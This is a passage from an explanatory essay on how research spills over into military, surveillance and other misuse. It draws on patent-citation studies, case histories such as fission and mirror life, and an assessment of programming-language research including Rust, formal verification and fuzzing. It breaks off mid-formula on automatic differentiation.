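The three researchers then sorted German patents by company, in case defence companies were filing AI work under other headings. They again found almost no exchange. In one case a defence company cited another's AI patent (Airbus citing Lockheed Martin), and in three cases a civilian company cited a defence company. Those three citations point to spillover from military to civilian work, whereas a researcher worried about weapons would be looking for spillover in the other direction.

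Schmid and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that AI passes easily from civilian to military industry. Their sample is too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. Even if all 724 patents had been AI patents, a rate of 1.4% would have produced only about ten cases. The patent classes are also narrow, so a system that recognises tanks in drone footage might be filed under image processing, outside the AI class they searched. They also did not cover the United States, China or Japan, where most AI patents come from.

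Schmid and colleagues also point out that methods can move from civilian to military research without anyone citing a patent. For example, the Fraunhofer Institute of Optronics, System Technologies and Image Exploitation in Germany has both civilian and military units, so its researchers can take a method from a self-driving car project and use it in a project for the armed forces. Schmid and colleagues therefore recommend that people assessing military uses of AI look at companies and research institutes rather than patents.

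### Computer vision and surveillance

In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues studied surveillance by analysing papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main conferences, and the patents that cite them. The data cover more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents, according to Nature Asia's press release (2025).

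The researchers examined a random sample of 100 papers and patents in detail and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. In the larger collection, the number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

Birhane told Trinity College Dublin that the study found "pervasive and normalised surveillance" in computer vision research, although people generally believe only a small portion of it is harmful. The team also noticed that papers often call people "objects", which makes it harder to see how the research could be used. For example, a paper on object detection may be largely about detecting pedestrians.

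The fivefold rise in the number of these papers is good evidence that surveillance companies use academic vision research. But the field grew enormously over the same period, so the rise alone doesn't show that a typical paper became more likely to contribute to surveillance.

The 90% figure is harder to interpret because extracting data about humans covers much more than harmful surveillance. It includes recognising faces, detecting people in everyday activities and analysing the places they use, such as homes, streets and offices. A driverless car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, and a cleaning robot has to map a living room. A system usually becomes harmful surveillance only if someone also stores the data, connects it to particular people and uses it against them.

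Scholars disagree about whether the definition of surveillance should include harm. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) describe a neutral definition, under which surveillance means paying attention to a person or to facts associated with them, and a negative one, which requires actual or potential harm, coercion or control. They prefer the negative one. The 90% figure is closer to the neutral definition, so it better describes the share of papers that could help someone watch people than the share that do harm.

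Extraction of human data is still a worrying sign, since a police force could use the same pedestrian detector to follow demonstrators. But software can also do harm without any data about humans. For example, software that picks out buildings to bomb in aerial photographs might not count as extracting human data.

A narrower definition gives a very different result. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, trained software to identify the problem each paper addressed, and applied it to about 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They counted a paper as surveillance research if it worked on one of six tasks:

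- recognising faces
- re-identifying a person in different videos or places
- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

Only 5.5% of the papers did. The share was fairly stable over the five years and between about 4% and 8% in most regions. Even these tasks have harmless uses, such as tagging friends in photographs, so not all of these papers are harmful.

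In other ways the figure is too low. Acharya and colleagues excluded general-purpose tasks, which appeared in about half of the 2019 papers, and vehicle tracking. Object detection counts as general-purpose, so Redmon's YOLO would probably not be surveillance research by this measure, although its use in surveillance was one of his reasons for leaving the field. The share of vision research that contributes to surveillance therefore depends mostly on whether one counts general-purpose tools. Counting them makes sense for indirect hazard, because most spillovers happen through them, but a fair comparison would then also count general-purpose tools from other fields.

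### Why the figures look so different

The studies differ in their definitions and in how many citation steps they follow. Caviggioli and colleagues counted only direct citations from one patent to another. Counting longer chains makes military use look much more common, just as it connected most scientific papers to a patent in the study of citation distances. Suppose that each invention has an independent 1.4% chance of a direct military citation and that five later inventions cite it. Then about 8% of inventions would be within two steps of a military patent, 35% within three and 89% within four.

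Real chains would grow more slowly because citations cluster within fields. Still, a researcher could report almost any figure between 1% and 90% by choosing how far to follow the chains.

How often military patents cite civilian inventions also depends on how many military patents there are. They make up 0.9% of the Joint Research Centre's data. If three randomly chosen patents cite a civilian invention, the chance that at least one of them is military is about 2.7%. The actual rate among cited inventions is 2.4%, which is about what one might expect if military inventors cited civilian work as freely as anyone else, so the low rate does not mean that something is keeping civilian ideas out of weapons.

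Like the citation matrix, these counts all leave out secret work. Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use inventions*, note that sensitive patents may become public only at the end of their life, or never. Civilian companies keep trade secrets too, and the study does not estimate how much more secretive the defence sector is. So nobody knows how far to adjust the 1.4%, though correcting for secrecy alone would raise it.

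Some errors instead make the military count too high. The military category includes bullet-proof tyres and air-raid shelters, which mainly protect people, and everything owned by a company that gets most of its revenue from arms.

The Joint Research Centre study also barely measures surveillance. Caviggioli and colleagues considered "surveillance" as a military keyword but rejected it because it picked up every kind of monitoring. A patent on face recognition for the police would therefore normally count as civilian. Someone who left computer vision over privacy concerns could not use the 1.4% figure to judge whether they were right to leave.

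### How much fields differ

Military patents cite inventions in nano-technology about 17 times as often as inventions in food chemistry, and inventions in computer technology about nine times as often. Differences between fields in secrecy and patenting habits would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, so this is evidence that some fields contribute substantially more to weapons than others.

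The ranking of fields can change, however. Between 2002–2005 and 2006–2009, the rate for nano-technology, measured over the five years after each invention, fell by 2.25 percentage points. Nano-technology was the smallest field in the data, so a few patents could change its rate a lot, but it was also the field that looked most dangerous. Most of the other changes were much smaller. For example, the rates for engines and transport each rose by about a quarter of a percentage point or less.

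These rates also measure how often military inventors use a field, not how much harm results. They exclude misuse that involves no patent, such as a terrorist releasing an altered virus, so the lower rate for pharmaceuticals (0.8%, against 3.6% for telecommunications) doesn't show that the field is safer.

For a computer scientist, the biggest limitation is that "computer technology" is a single category. It includes image processing, machine learning, speech recognition and memory chips, so 2.8% is an average over work with very different uses. Garcia and Katirai provide some evidence about computer vision. They examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found that 44% had military or surveillance ties. About a third of the sponsors with ties did not advertise them.

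Of the conference sponsors that work on face recognition, 83% were involved in surveillance. Of those that collect and label data, 79% had military or surveillance ties, mostly through contracts with defence and law enforcement agencies. Few sponsors in visual search and video editing had such ties. Some categories contain only a handful of companies, so the exact percentages don't mean much, and a sponsor's military business may be unrelated to the research at the conference. Still, the contrast between face recognition and video editing is wide enough to suggest that the choice of speciality within computer vision matters.

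Data labelling is an indirect hazard because military buyers need labelled pictures to train their systems. Research on fairness can also be useful for surveillance. At a 2020 conference, the surveillance company AnyVision paid for the prizes in a contest to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. Garcia and Katirai point out that the company, whose systems monitor Palestinians, has an obvious use for software that works well on darker faces.

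No comparable breakdown exists for programming languages or theory, and patents would be a poor way to make one. Schmid and colleagues explain that European patent law does not treat mathematical methods as inventions unless they form part of something with a technical character, such as a heart monitor that uses a neural network. A theorem that helped a missile designer would therefore usually not appear in a patent-to-patent count.

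## Can scientists foresee how their own field will be misused?

A patent citation appears only after someone has built on an invention, which is too late for a student deciding what to work on. The student has to rely on foresight, their own or someone else's. A warning helps only if it comes before they have spent years in a field, and it is a reason to change fields only if the danger lies in the whole field rather than in a few projects.

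### Nuclear fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper and soon thought of a way it might be done. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. Szilard had read a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which countries fight with atomic bombs, and he worried early on that his idea could lead to weapons. In 1936 he assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

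Szilard had his idea almost twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima, but he didn't know which element would work, and the first ones he considered didn't. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and thought they had made new, heavier elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified the real products in December 1938, and within weeks many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. Szilard asked colleagues abroad to hold back their results, but a group in Paris published key measurements in spring 1939. So physicists had a clear warning less than seven years before the first bombs, and only a few months to agree on secrecy.

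Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that later methods would have the same limits. A student who asks an expert about misuse may likewise get an answer that is accurate about current techniques but a poor guide to future ones.

A physicist who left the field in 1933 because of Szilard's idea would have been guessing, though correctly. By 1939 the evidence was much better, but it pointed to experiments with neutrons and uranium, a small part of nuclear physics.

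### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, though nobody has made one yet. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread with little to stop it.

In 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, chemists warned in a letter to *Science* that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks*). According to an estimate in a 2024 technical report, scientists could plausibly create mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years. If so, the first warning came 42 to 62 years before anyone could create them.

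Synthetic biologists, who design and build living systems, took little notice. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The foundation awarded two grants that year, worth nearly $4 million in total, towards making mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

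People outside the field revived the concern. The New York Times (2024) reports that Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies the risks of biotechnology, took it to the funder Open Philanthropy, but Ornes writes that someone at Open Philanthropy suggested the topic first and the organisation then funded Esvelt's research. In 2022 Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find a flaw in the argument, and none of them could.

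Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants, joined a group that tried to refute the danger but became convinced of it. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, arguing that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe. She told Ornes she was embarrassed that she hadn't raised the risks first.

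The builders missed the danger partly because mirror life depends on a spillover between two fields. Chemists were making ever larger mirror molecules, while synthetic biologists were learning to build ordinary cells from scratch. Glass says neither group knew how far the other had got. A student comparing the direct hazards of the two fields would have seen little danger in either.

The 2024 warning had quick effects. A few months later, two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. UNESCO has since recommended a global moratorium, and the Sloan Foundation and other large funders have said they will not pay for work that leads to a mirror microbe. *'Mirror life is a very,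 very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) reported no known group working on one.

Some scientists think the warning is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones and wouldn't survive well. Speakers at a 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking.

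Much of the concern is about bacteria escaping by accident, which isn't misuse. But two writers in Think Global Health argue that an extremist group could deliberately remove any safeguards the first builders had put in. They want governments to act before the technology exists, because such a group would be hard to stop afterwards.

Even those who accept the warning apply it only to a narrow line of work. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, are not a focus of concern. Scientists disagree about where to stop between molecules and organisms. Adamala would stop before making mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, while the Chinese molecular biologist Ting Zhu thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing for medicine.

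Chemists who make mirror drugs therefore have no obvious reason to leave the field, but their work may still pose some indirect risk. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that further progress on mirror parts could make a whole mirror organism cheaper and simpler to build.

### Gene therapy and vaccines

Gene therapists often use modified viruses, called viral vectors, to carry a useful gene into a patient's cells. In *Insidious Insights*, Sandbrink, Alley and colleagues (2022) warn that some research on these vectors could make it substantially easier to create or enhance a pandemic pathogen. They note that people have not traditionally associated gene therapy, vaccine research or virus-based cancer treatment with such risks.

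The warning came when doctors were already using several licensed gene therapies, much later in the field's development than the warning about mirror life. It describes a possible misuse, so nobody can yet say how far ahead of any harm it came. Esvelt is also a co-author of this warning, which suggests that a few people who look for such dangers find many of them.

The paper compares approaches within gene therapy and finds the least potential for misuse in methods that deliver genes without a virus. It doesn't recommend leaving the field. These methods are easier to manufacture and may suit repeated treatment better, but poor delivery has held them back. In this case, a researcher can choose the safer approach and still treat the same diseases.

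Vaccine researchers have a similar choice. *Biosecurity risks associated with vaccine platform technologies* (2022) compares vaccine platforms, methods that developers can reuse against different diseases. Some use a virus as a carrier, while others use RNA, DNA or proteins. The paper favours investment in RNA vaccines because work on them is less likely to reveal how to engineer a pathogen. Virus-based and DNA vaccines had nonetheless received a large share of research funding.

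These rankings are expert judgments, and nobody has checked them against actual cases of misuse. But they compare methods with the same purpose, which is easier than comparing whole fields. A student doesn't need to predict the future of biology to ask which of two vaccine methods yields more knowledge about altering viruses.

### Software for finding drugs

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to search for new medicines while avoiding molecules likely to be poisonous. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons then invited the company to speak at a conference about misuse. To prepare, its researchers searched for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours the software generated about 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons.

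Fabio Urbina and colleagues described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They admitted that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them, despite their long experience with such software. They made none of the molecules, and turning a list of predictions into a weapon would still take much more work. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, cite the 2022 paper as an example of how to publish a warning without the problematic details.

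The danger was easy to find once someone outside the company asked about it. It came from a narrow ability, predicting toxicity, that is meant to make medicines safer. A student who joined the company to work on drug safety might have ended up improving the part that someone could misuse.

### Why insiders miss things

Insiders know most about what a technique can do, but often know less about who might want to misuse it. The synthetic biologists at the 2019 meeting needed an immunologist, and the drug researchers needed someone who thought about chemical weapons. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (2024), a white paper from the Computing Community Consortium, similarly argues that in computing, affected communities easily see many harms that others miss.

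Nadya Bliss, a co-author who chairs the consortium, explains its main distinction in ASU News' *Anticipating how technology can be manipulated to cause harm*. A harm is "willfully unforeseen" if developers could have foreseen it with enough time and care but didn't, perhaps because they were rushing a product to market or knew only their own discipline. It is "justifiably unforeseen" if they would have missed it even with an intensive effort.

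By this standard, the drug researchers' oversight was wilful, although that is a harsh word for not having thought of something. The 2019 meeting's oversight was also wilful, since the warning had been in print for 27 years. Rutherford had a better excuse, because nobody in 1933 knew of a reaction that would work. The student can therefore avoid some surprises by reading old warnings and talking to people in other fields.

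### Asking researchers to forecast misuse

Famous cases are weak evidence of what ordinary researchers foresee. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software for working with human language. They asked about dual use in the sense of work that can be used for both benefit and harm.

Of the respondents, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% often or always thought about it. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8% said they took no steps. Another 22.7% chose tasks they believed were hard to misuse, the most common precaution. They didn't explain how they identified such tasks. One hoped "niche tasks" would not generalise into something harmful.

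Respondents also scored how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5:

| Area of language research | Average vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Applications | 4.3 |
| Ethics | 4.1 |
| Text generation | 3.8 |
| Machine learning methods | 3.2 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work) | 3.0 |
| Information extraction | 2.8 |
| Information retrieval and text mining | 2.7 |

These scores are a poor guide to which area is safest. People working on retrieval and text mining gave the lowest score, yet the harm they named was surveillance, and surveillance agencies need to search large amounts of text. Ethics researchers gave nearly the highest score, perhaps because they think about misuse more. Scores also varied widely between tasks in the same area, which is another reason to compare projects rather than whole areas.

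Only 48 of the 256 participants completed the survey, and some areas had as few as three answers. People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish, so the share of all language researchers who rarely think about misuse may be larger than in the survey.

But the respondents were good at naming kinds of misuse. They answered between April and June 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and their lists included disinformation, fraud and plagiarism. Righetti and Boulanin find the same pattern in robotics. It is easy to say that terrorists, criminals or armies might use a robot, but much harder to say how likely this is or how much harm would follow.

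They think the likelihood of misuse depends partly on the topic and partly on how finished the work is. Research on robot swarms offers more opportunities for misuse than research on surgical robots, and a tested software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. For example, Ukrainian drone makers have used Betaflight, a free flight-control program, in drones that explode on impact.

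Some computer scientists have tried to make this kind of forecasting routine. In 2018, Brent Hecht and others proposed that papers discuss possible harms and ways to reduce them, as Axios reported at the time. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required a statement of broader impact in every paper, though authors could write that the requirement did not apply to them. The conference replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021. USENIX Security, a computer security conference, required an ethics section in every submission for its 2025 meeting, according to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024).

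In 2021, Priyanka Nanayakkara and two colleagues analysed how specific and certain authors were in a sample of the NeurIPS statements, and which effects they mentioned, such as bias, privacy and job losses. In 2022, Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the statements and examined how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that researchers needed clearer guidance and better incentives.

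Neither study tested whether the predictions came true, and many would be hard to test. A statement like "This method could be used for surveillance" can hardly turn out false, since it gives no date, user or probability. A conference could test whether researchers can forecast misuse by asking them for the probability that a company will sell a surveillance product based on their method within five years, then checking the answers. Until someone does this on a large scale, the statements are better evidence of researchers' worries than of their ability to predict misuse.

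### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it fairly easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, Pang and Reinecke (2023) describe the first half of the dilemma in computing, where harms are hard to anticipate before people use a product in the real world.

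Individual researchers face a version of the same dilemma. A student can change fields easily at the start of a doctorate, when they know least about how their work will be used. Twenty years later they may know a good deal more, but leaving is harder because their skills, colleagues and perhaps a laboratory are tied to the field. Leaving also wouldn't withdraw the results they have already published.

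The dilemma is weaker for some technologies than for others. Chemists could describe the main danger of mirror bacteria in a short letter decades before anyone could build them. Stopping was also fairly easy in 2024, because no industry depended on mirror bacteria.

### Learning from famous cases

Famous cases are a biased sample of scientists' predictions. People remember G. H. Hardy's claim that number theory had no warlike use because cryptography later proved him wrong. They have little reason to remember mathematicians who said the same about their own work and were right. Szilard is famous partly because his fear came true, while many scientists have had fears that did not come true.

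Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 lines of research are seriously misused. Experts warn about 8 of those 10, but also about 99 of the 990 harmless ones. A historian who studied only the 10 misused lines would conclude that experts foresee 80% of serious misuse. A student who heeded every warning would avoid 107 lines of research, of which only 8, or about 7%, would be misused.

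The warnings would still be useful. Only 2 of the 893 lines of research without a warning would lead to serious misuse, so a line with a warning would be more than 30 times as likely to lead to it. A student choosing among equally attractive topics should therefore take even an unreliable warning seriously. A student who would have to give up valuable work to heed a warning needs to know how often such warnings are wrong, which can't be learned from famous cases.

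When people heed a warning, it can also become hard to tell whether the warning was right. In 1975 geneticists met at Asilomar in California because they feared that bacteria or viruses carrying new combinations of genes might escape from laboratories. They agreed to restrict their experiments, and the US government issued safety rules the following year. No such escape has caused an epidemic since, perhaps because the rules worked or perhaps because the danger was small. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, it will be equally hard to tell whether Adamala or Ellington was right.

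## Is programming-language research a low-risk choice?

Programming-language research, the field Joseph Redmon had moved to by early 2020, has no famous warning like Szilard's for a student to heed. Researchers in it work mainly on five subjects:

- Language design: deciding what programmers can write in a language and what the computer must do in response.
- Type systems: rules that sort a program's data into kinds, such as numbers and text, so that a computer can reject some mistakes before the program runs.
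- Compilers: programs that translate what programmers write into instructions for a processor.
- Program analysis: methods for examining programs automatically, usually to find errors.
- Formal verification: proving mathematically that a program does what a precise description, called a specification, requires.

Most results in these areas can't hurt anyone on their own. A paper about type rules doesn't help anyone break into a particular bank, and a proof that a compiler works correctly doesn't help anyone track a dissident. Program analysis is the exception, because attackers can use error-finding tools to find vulnerabilities.

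Language designers can also leave openings for attackers without meaning to. A lecture slide from Redmon's university, the University of Washington's *Social and Ethical Issues in Programming Language Design*, includes the question of whether language designers can do harm, and the C language suggests that they can. Its designers at Bell Labs wanted speed on the small machines of the early 1970s, so a C program doesn't check whether it is writing past the end of a block of memory. In 1988 the Morris worm reached thousands of computers, partly by sending a C program more text than it had room for.

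### Memory-safe languages

A program is memory-safe if it can read and write only the memory that holds its own current data. C programs often break this rule by reading or writing past the end of a block of memory, or by using a block after releasing it for reuse. An attacker who controls the contents of that memory can sometimes make the program carry out the attacker's instructions.

Java and Python prevent most of these errors by managing memory while the program runs, which slows the program down. Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, relies mostly on checks made before the program runs. Every piece of data has one owner, and other parts of the program can only borrow it. The compiler works out how long each borrow lasts and rejects any program that could use the data after its owner has released it.

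Google now writes much of the new code for Android in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws fell from more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. Google had found one such flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++.

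The real gap is probably smaller than 5,000 to one. People have had much longer to find flaws in the C code, and one flaw is very little to base a rate on. But even if Android's Rust contained 49 undiscovered flaws, the rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the historical rate.

Rust also made development easier. Android's programmers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and spent 25% less time reviewing Rust changes. Criminals can benefit from this too, and the gang behind BlackCat, ransomware that appeared in 2021, wrote it in Rust. But defenders gain much more, because criminals could already write effective ransomware in older languages, while decades of careful programming in C had not eliminated memory errors.

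The benefits of this spillover are the ones Rust's designers intended, so it was easy to foresee. It also depended heavily on academic work. Rust's borrowing rules draw on research into types that track memory, including work on Cyclone, a safer version of C that researchers at AT&T and Cornell developed in the early 2000s.

### Flaws that Rust doesn't prevent

Some code has to do things that Rust's compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library. Programmers mark this code "unsafe" and take responsibility for its safety. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked unsafe, and the flaw that Google caught was in that part.

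In December 2025 the maintainers of the Linux kernel announced the first official vulnerability in its Rust code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68260 kernel* (2025) traces it to a timing error around an unsafe operation. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* reports that attackers could use it only to crash the machine, and that the maintainers announced more than 150 flaws in C code alongside it. The kernel contains far more C than Rust, so these counts don't show that Rust is 150 times safer. Kobzol's *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (2026) also warns against comparing such counts, because the Rust and C/C++ communities treat potential memory flaws differently.

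Programmers who write only safe Rust still depend on unsafe code written by others. Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system to search Rust's standard library, the basic code that nearly all Rust programs use. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several memory flaws there, some of which entirely safe code could trigger. The library's developers had wrongly assumed that other code would not stop halfway through an operation, or that users' code or the underlying system would behave correctly.

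*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate. Anthropic's model found the flaw but couldn't turn it into a working attack. Rust also doesn't prevent many mistakes unrelated to memory. Kobzol gives the example of a programmer who forgets to restrict the administrators' page to administrators.

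### Rewriting old code with AI

Rust protects only code written in it, and replacing old code used to take years. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer. In May 2026, Bun's creator had Anthropic's Claude translate it into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes.

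The job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The Rust version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since repaired. Bun was an unusually good candidate because its tests make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

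The translation also carried over some of the old risk. An AI-generated audit that Bun (2026) published during the work counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that programmers could convert about 9,300 of them to safe code but not the other 4,000 or so. It also found functions marked as safe that weren't. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes a smaller AI-assisted rewrite, of a C library for GIF images.

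AI agents that rewrite code could make language research more useful, because people no longer have to replace old code by hand to adopt a better language. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Niko Matsakis (2026) argues that language design still matters and that Rust suits AI agents well. Matsakis isn't neutral, since he has spent his career designing languages, including Rust, and admits to moments of dread about AI. But Sumner's experience supports his view, since the AI agents could use the compiler's error messages to correct their own work, though an agent writing malware could do the same.

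### Verified software and a military helicopter

A proof can rule out more kinds of error than Rust's compiler can. The best-known demonstration came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the American military research agency DARPA. Computerworld put the cost of the HACMS aircraft project at US$18 million over four and a half years. The partners included Boeing and NICTA, an Australian research centre that supplied seL4, a verified kernel that isolates a computer's programs from one another.

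When the HACMS program started, a team of professional hackers could take over both a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. DARPA's *HACMS* describes how researchers used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and divided its main computer into sealed partitions. They then took the same approach with the helicopter.

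The hackers had six weeks to break into the new helicopter software and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the partition that ran the camera, but they couldn't get out of it. They failed again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots aboard.

DARPA was judging its own programme, but it later invited anyone at the hacking conference DEF CON to attack the quadcopter. The programme manager said nobody succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. However, *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but make the aircraft fail.

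HACMS also shows why researchers need to judge military funding and military use separately. Fisher, the programme's founding manager, explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that any researcher could work on the open-source quadcopter, while only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter. Military money therefore paid for public tools as well as a military application. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, NICTA made seL4 open source in July 2014, so a hospital or a foreign army could use it too.

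Armies can use published results even if the student who produced them turned down DARPA money, and accepting the money doesn't mean that the work mainly serves armies. The source of funding is still some evidence of how the sponsor hopes to use the work, and in this case the military use was in the programme's name.

The helicopter stood in for one that American special forces fly, and DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. A student who objects to any contribution to armies should count all of these uses. They matter less for misuse risk, because the helicopter could fly and fight without verification, which stops an enemy from taking it over and so protects its crew and people nearby.

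Verification was long too expensive for most civilian software. In CompCert, a verified C compiler, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). AI is making proofs much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026).

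According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these guarantees cover only particular ways of calling the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer. More generally, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and what to assume.

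Trying to prove that a program is correct also reveals its bugs. Claude found hundreds of bugs in software libraries this way. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents model part of Python's main implementation in a proof language, which led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of those bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. An attacker could find bugs the same way without reporting them.

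### Finding flaws for both sides

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Barton Miller at the University of Wisconsin made it a class project in 1988, after a storm caused noise on his phone line that crashed programs he was using. Symbolic execution, which James King described at IBM in 1976, treats the input as an algebraic unknown, x, and records the conditions x must meet to reach each part of the program. A program called a solver then looks for a value that meets them.

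Suppose a program crashes only when x + 5 = 1,000,000, where x is a 32-bit whole number. Random guessing would take about 4 billion tries on average, but a solver finds x = 999,995 almost immediately. That number can be used by a developer to test a repair or by an attacker to start planning a break-in.

Defenders have used these tools on a large scale. Microsoft's bug-finding systems caught thousands of defects with the solver Z3, according to Lean (2026). Attackers can automate the work as well. In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, seven computer systems found flaws in unfamiliar programs, used those flaws to attack their rivals, and repaired their own copies without human help.

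Carlini and colleagues say that early fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but that fuzzing has since become a critical part of defence. Google's OSS-Fuzz, for instance, tests important open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to follow the same path, although attackers may have the advantage at first. Anthropic sells such models, so it has an interest in this forecast, but the history of fuzzing supports the forecast. Developers can test their software before release and fix the flaws they find, though they lose that advantage when repairs are slow to reach users.

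AI may also be reducing the importance of program-analysis research. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a model to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules, usually without crashing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results for 21 known bugs:

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the broken rule |
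|---|---|---|
| AI review of the code | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution run by AI | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model found by reading |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

This was a hard test for fuzzing, which works best on bugs that cause crashes. Program analysis is still used to check the AI's reports of memory errors. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, to separate real bugs from false reports. All 112 bugs they reported to Firefox's developers were real. AddressSanitizer is free, and an attacker's model can use it too.

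Once computers were on networks, it was easy to foresee that attackers would use these methods, though probably not when King was writing in 1976. Programming-language research contributed a good deal to the field's progress in finding flaws. Defenders seem to have gained more than attackers so far, but by a smaller margin than with memory-safe languages. The margin is smaller because discovering a flaw starts a race to repair it before attackers exploit it, whereas a compiler that rejects a flaw keeps it out of the finished program.

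### Automatic differentiation and compilers for AI

To train a neural network, engineers need to know how a small change in each of its adjustable numbers, or weights, would change its error. They could measure this for one weight at a time. If L is the error, w the list of weights and ε a tiny change to weight number i alone, the effect of that weight is roughly

[L(w with wᵢ + ε) − L(w)] / ε

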